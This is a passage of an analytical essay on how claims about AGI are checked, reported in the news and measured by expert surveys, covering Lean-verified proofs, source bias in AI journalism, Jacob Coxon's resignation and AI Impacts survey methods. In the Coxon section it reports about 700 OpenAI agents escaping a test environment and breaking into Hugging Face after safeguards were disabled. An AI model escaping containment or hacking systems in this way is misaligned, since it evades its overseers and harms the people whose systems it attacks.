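A qualified person found the flaw within weeks and explained it clearly. But the reply appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original, only in 2026, more than a year after Guerzhoy first posted it. The original, meanwhile, had been publicized in a university press release. By April 2026, the paper by van Rooij and colleagues had 24 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Some of those may be critical, and the journal version of the reply is too recent for a fair comparison. Van Rooij did not mention the objection in the 2026 press release, so psychologists who read it would not have learned from it that anyone disputed the result.

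Most readers could not have found the flaw. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group's *AI and ML*, a discussion among scholars who use computers in the humanities, recommended the paper. He admitted that he wasn't particularly comfortable with complexity theory, but said he couldn't find a fault in the proof. A reader in a hurry could easily conclude from his message that the proof had been checked.

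Van Rooij and colleagues deserve credit for stating their claim formally. Guerzhoy argues in the 2026 paper that he could find the flaw only because they had done so. When he tried to translate other well-known sceptical arguments into mathematics, including LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world, he found that many reduced to an unproven claim about what such systems can learn from a feasible amount of data. Nobody can refute such an argument by finding a faulty step, so checking it can take far longer. Vague claims therefore have an unfair advantage over precise ones if readers count the lack of a refutation in a claim's favour.

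Other claimed proofs need the attention of the same few specialists. *The infinite choice barrier*, a post on LessWrong, claims to show that AGI is "formally impossible" no matter how much engineering goes into it. Someone who understands the mathematics would have to check that argument from the beginning, because Guerzhoy's objection to a different proof may not apply to it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

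Mathematicians faced a similar problem long before AI. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* reports that many people claim to have solved the biggest problems in mathematics and physics, and often email their solutions to scientists and journalists. When Michael Atiyah claimed in 2018 to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, experts looked at his five pages almost at once because he had won both of the field's most prestigious prizes. They might never have looked at the same pages from a stranger. The mathematician Daniel Litt judged the proof incorrect, or at best far from complete.

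On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against basic rules of logic. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day.

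No person could have read the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to be in the others. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, and that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments. People could therefore be confident that the proof was correct long before anyone fully understood it.

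Lean reverses Simon's point about who bears the burden of information, because the person making the claim has to write out every step and everyone else can check the result with little effort. Writing out the steps used to be slow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes how earlier projects to put major proofs into Lean needed teams of volunteers. Now that AI can do much of this work, a claim can take little effort both to make and to check. In the model, k falls almost to zero, so even a huge N does little harm. In a Lean community discussion (2025), one member hoped that better tools would make it easy to deal with cranks, though he wondered whether that was naive. Another recalled how quickly people had found ways to cheat a proposed system for rewarding verified proofs.

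People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the Lean statement a translation and warns that the kernel can't detect a mistake in it. The people who certified the Riemann proof did check the statement. A Lean check can also cover only some of the claims in the accompanying papers. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is false if any space has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample, while the papers also make broader claims, including that infinitely many exist.

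Because of the same limitation, Lean would probably not have caught the mistake in van Rooij and colleagues' argument. Guerzhoy accepts that their proof can work if D is allowed to be any distribution that a computer can sample from. Lean could then certify the theorem, and the university could announce that a computer had verified it, but the inference from arbitrary data to human behaviour would still be wrong. Formalising the theorem might also be a lot of work. In June 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow complained in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he couldn't get an AI to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact in complexity theory, though this may well have become easier since.

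A proof assistant such as Lean cannot verify the claim that AGI is near, because the claim depends on how AGI is defined, what today's systems can do, and how quickly they will improve. Forecasters can still make such claims easier to check by giving a definition, a date and a test that would count as failure, which might save each checker several hours of working out what the forecast means. Proofs produced by AI are good evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but they don't establish how soon it will do most other intellectual work.

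### How scarce attention differs from bias

A shortage of checkers doesn't by itself favour either side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that believers in near-term AGI make 800 claims in a year, doubters make 200, and there is time to check 100. If checkers choose at random, they will examine about 80 of the believers' claims and 20 of the doubters', which is 10% of each. That leaves about 720 of the believers' claims unchecked and 180 of the doubters'. If readers are swayed by the number of claims they see, the side that makes more gains an advantage, even when its claims are no less accurate.

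Checkers' own sympathies also matter more when their time is scarce. If they could check all 1,000 claims, their preferences wouldn't affect which ones were checked. With time for only 100, checkers who dislike the doubters could examine half of the doubters' claims and none of the believers'. Even if every check were accurate, readers would think that only doubters make mistakes.

Researchers have measured almost none of this directly in the AGI debate. Simon described a general problem, and the numbers in the model are made up because nobody has established the real ones. Researchers could start by taking a random sample of 200 claims, half from each side, and recording how many received a detailed public check within a year, how long each check took and how many of the original readers saw it. The sample would have to be random because a claim that nobody has examined leaves no record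 of its flaws. People know about the flaw in van Rooij and colleagues' proof only because Guerzhoy looked for it.

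## How news coverage selects and frames claims about AGI

Most people hear about AGI from the news, so a careful check of a claim helps them only if a reporter mentions it. Reporters choose which claims to cover, whom to call for comment, and whether a doubt goes in the second paragraph or the twentieth. An editor then writes a headline that many people read without opening the article. Any of these choices can make a claim look stronger or weaker than it is, even when every sentence in the article is true.

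Companies start with an advantage because the release of a new model is an event, while the familiar kinds of mistake that models still make are ongoing and so are rarely news. The company can also prepare quotations and offer reporters an interview beforehand. A critic who wants to check the claim may need weeks, by which time the story is old. Sceptical claims can also benefit from an announcement, as van Rooij's did when her university issued a press release.

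News reporters generally avoid giving their own opinions, so doubt tends to appear in an article as a quotation. How much doubt readers see depends heavily on whom the reporter interviews.

### Whom reporters call

The best-known counts of sources in AI coverage predate ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, examined eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream British outlets. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Industry accounted for 33% of the different sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, while academia accounted for 17%.

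These figures don't prove that reporters favoured the industry, since companies may have produced most of what was new in AI, and a product launch can prompt a critical article. It is harder to excuse reporters for rarely asking whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product was meant to solve.

The Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, looked at which academics appeared in the news. The researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the same number in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each one between 1980 and September 2019. The ten most mentioned scholars received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned. The researchers found no statistically significant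 relation between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them.

Ties to industry were the strongest predictor of mentions. The 16% of scholars with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. These totals imply that scholars with industry ties were mentioned, on average, about nine times as often as those without. The researchers' statistical model, which also accounted for factors such as field and career length, put the ratio at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, though both estimates were very uncertain. Twelve people received nearly two-thirds of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties, so a few celebrities could greatly change the ratio.

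Researchers may also have been famous before they took industry jobs, because technology companies were hiring prominent academics. One British journalist complained that every academic in the field "ends up working at DeepMind". Companies also have bigger press offices than universities, and another journalist estimated that they received at least one email a day mentioning AI.

Reporters' working habits would concentrate attention on a few people even without press officers. Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to people who speak well and answer quickly, since a new source may take time to find and then say nothing usable. Some admitted taking quotations from other outlets' articles or from press releases. If reporters choose experts partly because other reporters have quoted them, the experts quoted first will keep being quoted, whether or not they know more than others.

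The study shows that British and American readers heard from a small and unusual group of researchers, and that many who seemed to be independent academics also had ties to companies. It can't show that these ties made coverage more favourable to AGI, because it counted names and didn't record what the scholars said about the subject. LeCun spent years at Meta, yet during that time he told the public that truly intelligent machines were far off.

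### An AI that can apparently do anything

British coverage also encouraged readers to expect something like AGI without using the term. In a later paper, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen called this "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together seem capable of solving nearly any problem. They argued that news outlets created this expectation through their choice of sources and comparisons.

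The articles in the 2018 study presented AI as a solution in areas as different as cancer, renewable energy and coffee delivery. Each article may have described a real system accurately. But a reader who sees the word "AI" in all of them may imagine a single technology with all those abilities, though the program that examines scans can't deliver coffee. Executives' predictions about what "AI" will do next add to this impression, as do comparisons with electricity, which suggest that AI will eventually be useful for everything.

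Brennen, Howard and Nielsen closely read news articles, a method that can show how an impression arises but not how many readers form it. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University whom Nielsen quotes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, complained in 2024 that the media think of AI as a single entity, which he said it isn't.

The complaint that news coverage leads readers to credit one system with the abilities of several is weaker now than in 2018, when nearly every system could do only one kind of task. GPT-6 Astra can formalise a mathematical proof and operate a computer, so a reader who credits one system with both abilities is right. Readers can still infer too much from a success in one area, since Astra's scores varied widely between tests.

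### Worried coverage that still expects AGI

Coverage has become more anxious since 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to label the role AI played in each of about 49,000 sentences, such as the subject of a warning. After the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and AI became more closely associated with danger. The sample came from Google searches, which may have favoured recent articles, and this could account for part of the rise. The sample also left out paywalled newspapers such as the New York Times.

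North American coverage is especially cautious. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each article, summarise it in keywords and classify the article as negative, neutral or positive. North American articles were much more likely to have morals about risk, greed and exploitation, and less likely to have morals about progress or cooperation.

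Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were negative about AI in particular or about most things. They compared the AI articles with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same searches but weren't mainly about AI. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with about 41% of the others. North American news was therefore less negative about AI than about other subjects, but more negative about AI than news in the other regions, where between 13% and 15% of AI articles were negative.

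Comparing only articles of similar tone reduced the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The smaller gap probably understates any special concern about AI, because worry about AI may itself make an article negative, and adjusting for tone removes that worry along with general gloom. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem and is better evidence. Both comparisons depend on how language models interpret a story, although human readers found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant.

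The 2018 finding that British coverage amplified companies' claims and the 2026 finding that North American coverage was full of warnings don't necessarily conflict. They concern different countries and years and, more importantly, an article's tone doesn't reveal whether its writer accepts that AGI is coming. "AGI will take your job by 2030" is negative and "AGI will cure your illness by 2030" is positive, but both writers treat the date as settled. A writer who says that AGI is decades away may likewise be delighted or disappointed.

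Nielsen reports that many technologists find news coverage of AI relentlessly negative, and that the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented journalism that emphasizes the risk of extinction. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and had an economic slant. So complaints about "killer robots" and complaints about hype can both be fair. A reporter can write either kind of story without asking whether the predicted system is possible, whether current methods would produce it, or when it might arrive.

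To measure how much coverage neglects those questions, readers would have to record, for each article that predicts AGI or something like it, whether anyone in the article gives a reason to doubt the prediction. Piper and Pearman have released their data, so somebody could start with the articles they collected.

### What publishers stand to gain

News publishers have financial interests in AI. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in May 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon. Publishers also fear losing readers. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* warned that generative AI could upend the news industry by giving people more efficient ways to get information.

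It is hard to say which way these interests would bias coverage of AGI. A publisher that licenses its articles to an AI company has reason to want that company to prosper and license more. A publisher that is suing an AI company has reason to portray it as a wrongdoer, but not as incompetent, since the publisher's losses will look larger if the AI is good enough to replace its journalism. Both could find it convenient to believe that AI is very powerful. Any publisher also gains from stories that people click on, and forecasts of utopia or extinction attract more readers than forecasts of modest improvement.

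An owner's business interests may not affect a newsroom's coverage. The Journal's parent company had a deal with OpenAI, but the Journal still got the first interview with Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. One article can't show that the deal had no influence. A better test would compare an outlet's coverage in the two years before and after it signed a deal with the coverage of similar outlets that signed none.

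Charities and foundations also fund some AI journalism. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a very hostile account, describes a Tarbell fellowship that pays AI reporters' salaries for up to two years while they work at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. Dossier calls the result a "fear factory". It is reasonable to worry that a funder chose the reporters, because choosing who covers a subject can bias the coverage without changing anyone's mind, just as industry money can bias a research field. But Dossier's label assumes that the reporters' warnings are wrong. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat at the same outlet would show whether the fellows are more likely to treat AGI as imminent.

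Training for journalists may influence coverage in another direction. Data & Society describes a Pulitzer Center programme that teaches thousands of journalists around the world how to cover AI. Its leader, Karen Hao, spoke at an event on challenging AI hype and the power of the technology industry. A fellowship or course may improve articles at a newspaper short of specialist reporters, but readers should be able to find out who funded it.

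### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure of a race in which each company continues because it expects a competitor to go faster if it stops.

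Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

The story spread much further than earlier warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Coxon told Wired that the difference was mainly due to timing. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in July about 700 AI agents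 built by OpenAI had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a French AI platform. Public opinion in the United States had also turned against data centres.

Lichtenberg offers another explanation, the "availability cascade", in which hearing a claim repeatedly makes people find it more plausible and repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

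The post had some help spreading. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive beforehand, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes the interviews that followed. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that Coxon also told safety campaigners about the post and asked them to share it. He considers this normal practice and thinks nobody expected such a response. *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) quotes a Washington Post article in which Coxon denied working with any organisation to promote the post in advance. Even a carefully planned launch would not be evidence for or against the warning.

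Editors made the claims simpler and stronger. Coxon had described what AI developers believe, but the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented this as his own claim. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began by saying that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, up to 2036. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence produced by self-improving AI. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* included this qualification in the article but not in the headline.

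The most important omission for anyone interested in AGI was how much of Hubinger's estimate depended on a forecast that superintelligence would arrive. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, then

P(extinction by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, if superintelligence arrives by then)

Someone who thinks superintelligence is 80% likely by 2036, with a 13% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, would put the risk of extinction at 10.4%. For someone who thinks it is only 15% likely but 70% likely to be fatal, the risk is 10.5%. Both could say "more than 10%", even though they disagree profoundly about whether superintelligence is coming. Hubinger's figure implies only that he thinks superintelligence by 2036 is more than 10% likely. A reporter could have learned much more by asking him for both probabilities.

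### Whether reporters trusted insiders too much

The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists had shown little interest in where the claims came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, reporters believed people in the industry, whether they predicted wonders or disaster, and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

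In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith and suggests what interviewers should have asked. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, since anybody who read the news could have given the same answer. He also wanted somebody to ask how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Both are good questions that require no technical knowledge.

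The break-in shows why reporters needed outside experts. Many reports said that the model had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that people could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention, but Lambert says that in some cases OpenAI didn't know about the hacks for weeks. Readers needed both facts to judge whether the incident supported Coxon's warning.

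Some news coverage included critics. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC she was "shocked" by the posts, according to GDN Online. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) records that the BBC had quoted Bender in May in an article about why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. Forlini criticised Coxon in Fortune for offering no documents or specific examples, and quoted two other journalists who agreed. These examples don't show how often reporters consulted critics or how near the top of an article their views appeared, and Ball and Bender give no count either.

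Some critics also got the claim wrong. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness, and says Coxon falsely believes that it "has gone sentient". In the posts that Khaleej Times quotes at length, Coxon warns about systems that will "soon" be superhuman and doesn't mention sentience. Readers who know of Coxon only from Bode could easily dismiss a claim that Coxon hadn't made.

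The best reply to Ball and Bender is that insiders know things outsiders don't, such as how quickly unreleased models are improving. Lambert disagrees with many insiders about extinction and about how far AI can speed up its own development, but he says many of them bet on AI's progress early and have been "right again and again". He also thinks working at these companies, especially Anthropic, distorts people's judgement because colleagues treat extreme views as normal. An insider's forecasts could therefore be both well informed and too confident.

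Whether to trust an insider depends on the claim. Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and three of them publicly agreed with him. He was fairly well placed to judge how fast models were improving. He had no obvious expertise in how a superhuman system might kill everybody, which depends partly on biology, weapons and infrastructure. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reproduces a comment in which Marcus made a similar distinction. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found his account of what people inside the companies think plausible and disconcerting.

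Coxon also had less to gain from his warning than most insiders would. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which could benefit if investors believed that superintelligence was near, though he had just accused the company of acting irresponsibly.

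Hubinger also spoke against his employer's interest, about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. This lends credibility to the damaging claim in his post, that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. It lends much less to the implied forecast that superintelligence might arrive within ten years, because that forecast suits a company trying to build it. Reporters who treated the whole post as a reluctant confession gave the forecast too much weight.

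### Questions that would improve the coverage

Marcus had asked for better reporting before Coxon resigned. His *Promises are cheap* criticises the Financial Times for publishing predictions by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, without enough context. Marcus wants newspapers to report an executive's conflicts of interest and record of past predictions, and to ask independent experts more often. He argues that executives make such predictions because they face no consequences for being wrong.

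All three suggestions are sensible, and reporters should apply them to sceptics too. An article that quotes Marcus against Suleyman could mention that Marcus has argued against language models for years and give his record. Reporters should also be careful about calling a source independent. The Reuters Institute recommended a wider range of academics, but according to its own figures, a professor may have a second job at a technology company. Reporters could ask every source about jobs, shares and research funding, as some scientific journals do.

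Disclosing interests wouldn't have fixed the headlines about Coxon. To fix them, reporters would need to say whether a person's claim is about possibility, methods or dates, give the definition of AGI that person is using, and ask what evidence would change the person's mind. When the claim is a probability, they could ask which events it combines. Editors could keep the words that show whose belief a headline describes.

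There is little evidence that these practices work. Marcus and the Reuters Institute did not test the ones they recommend. One British journalist told the institute that their outlet had begun to track the gender of its sources, but the study doesn't say whether this changed who appeared in its coverage.

The copying between news outlets that makes the same few experts famous can evidently also spread the results of a check on someone's financial interests. In one small example, Axios asked Coxon about his shares, and within a day or so Gizmodo and Forlini had repeated the answer. But both repeated only that he had given up his Anthropic shares and left out the ones he still held in OpenAI.

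Any new practice also has to suit journalists who work to tight deadlines and, in some cases, traffic targets. A newsroom could keep a shared file listing prominent forecasters' financial interests and predictions, with dates for the predictions, so that a reporter could add two accurate sentences of background in a few minutes. The file would need regular updates, since people change jobs and sell shares.

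News sites could test some of these changes cheaply, because many already show different headlines to different readers to see which gets more clicks. They could show half of an article's readers a headline saying that AI could end humanity by 2030, and the other half a headline that attributes the belief to AI researchers and gives the probability. A short questionnaire would show which group better understood who had made the claim, how likely the researchers thought it was, and by what date. Comparing clicks would show how many readers an outlet would lose by choosing the more accurate headline.

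## How expert surveys are shaped by who answers and how they are asked

Asking thousands of researchers the same question should correct for reporters' habit of quoting the same few people, but the results still depend on whom the organisers invite, who chooses to answer, and how the questions are worded. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, a change of wording moved the expected date of human-level AI by 56 years.

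### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey that Scott Alexander cited on extinction. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old at publication and dated from the month OpenAI announced o3.

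AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Both standards are higher than most definitions of AGI because they include physical work and allow no other exceptions.

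The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each outcome a 50% chance of having happened. The figures for earlier rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
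| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so differences between respondents can hardly explain such a large and persistent gap. An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so machines should become able to do every job at about the same time as they become able to beat people at every task. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that can do everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations".

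Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out some differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later.

Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the task and occupation forecasts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and estimated that respondents gave machines an 80% chance of being able to do every task by 2110, but only a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation. If disruption were the only reason, respondents would have to think it 37.5% likely that some disaster would hold automation back until 2110, since 0.80 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.50. A few researchers may believe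 this, but it would be a surprising view for the group as a whole.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This directs attention to the hardest cases, whereas somebody asked about "every task" may think of typical ones. AI Impacts could test this by first asking half of the tasks group to name the hardest task they can think of. Some respondents may also believe a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result, although the definition was meant to cover the whole job.

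The form of the answer also affects the date. In 2023, half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of an AI milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead. On the question about tasks, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years in the group that named years. In the group that gave chances, the median was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get 2047. It also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human ability since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years.

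A forecast of "a 50% chance by 2042" is an average of individual forecasts, and doesn't mean that half of researchers expect human-level AI by then. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves year by year, and the result can match almost nobody's view. Suppose half of the respondents are sure machines will be able to do every job by 2040, and the other half are sure this won't happen before 2200. The averaged chance is then 50% from 2040 until 2200, and a single respondent who changed sides could move the fifty-fifty date by 160 years. Real opinion is less extreme, but Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 answers about occupations. When respondents were in effect asked about 2100, one large group was nearly certain that full automation would be feasible by then, and another was nearly certain that it would not. This split may be why the date for occupations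 has changed so much between survey rounds.

People can accurately quote the survey to make AGI sound close (2042) or remote (2098). Adamczewski found evidence that the tasks date from the 2023 round had been reported far more widely than the occupations date. He suggests combining the two questions and giving a range instead of a single year. On his analysis, respondents in 2023 thought it 20% likely that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is right, but the range would keep readers from thinking that experts had settled on 2047.

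### The people who did not answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round of its survey didn't reply. This biases the results only if they would have answered differently from those who did, but the bias can then be large. Suppose half of the respondents expect human-level AI within 20 years, and people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then for every invited researcher who holds the view, two don't, so only a third of those invited hold it.

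AI Impacts takes several precautions against response bias. In 2023 its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid especially attracting people with strong opinions about AI risk. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. 15% of those invited replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method and says that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people can expect a response rate of around 10%. The 2023 rate was therefore normal for a survey of that size, but the people who replied may still differ in their views from those who didn't.

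Grace and colleagues used public records to compare random samples of 369 people who answered their 2023 survey and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with forecasts, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Including more of them would have made the overall forecast slightly earlier.

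Grace and colleagues also asked how much thought people had already given to when such AI would arrive. Only 7.6% said "a great deal", so enthusiasts can't have made up most of the sample. On a separate question, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. We can infer little from this about whether interest in AI affects the dates people give.

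These checks are better than those in most surveys, but they can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds. Two professors of the same age, country and citation count can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Grace knows of a few people who refused to take part because of their views. An informal poll, which she calls tiny, suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely.

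AI Impacts may already have the data to test more directly whether interest in AI affects forecasts. Before the main 2023 survey, it offered $50 to one randomly chosen twentieth of its list and nothing to another, and the money substantially raised the response rate. The people who answered only because of the money were presumably less interested in the subject. If early replies from the paid and unpaid groups gave similar forecasts, interest in AI probably had little effect on the predicted dates. But with roughly 1,000 people invited in each group, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

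The survey probably includes too few people from the frontier companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks so too, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers to survey. The shortage would be worse if industry researchers on its list were also less likely to reply, as they were in 2023. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey of 272 experts on AI risk, has the same shortage. Only nine people said they worked for a frontier company, or 4% of those whose type of employer was recorded.

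Staff at frontier AI companies probably expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, as Anthropic's survey of its own employees suggests, so a survey that leaves them out probably gives a later date. The effect on a median would be small. Suppose that these staff should make up 10% of a sample, that none of them answered, and that all of them would have given an earlier year for a 50% chance of AGI than the median respondent did. Adding them would move the median at most to the 44th percentile of the other respondents' answers. Their absence matters more if they know something that other researchers don't, but a survey that counts everyone equally would give that knowledge little weight even if they all replied. If their employment biases their judgement, the survey is better without them.

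Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, there would still be selection effects, because people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may therefore include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Self-selection can be far stronger at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, a Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people go to events about AI risk.

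The organisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from advanced AI, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so there is little reason to please the funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her best defence is that AI Impacts published all the questions and the anonymised answers, which allowed Adamczewski to recalculate the results with different methods and reach a noticeably different headline result.

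### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by repeatedly questioning a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI, meaning a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation within a cost limit.

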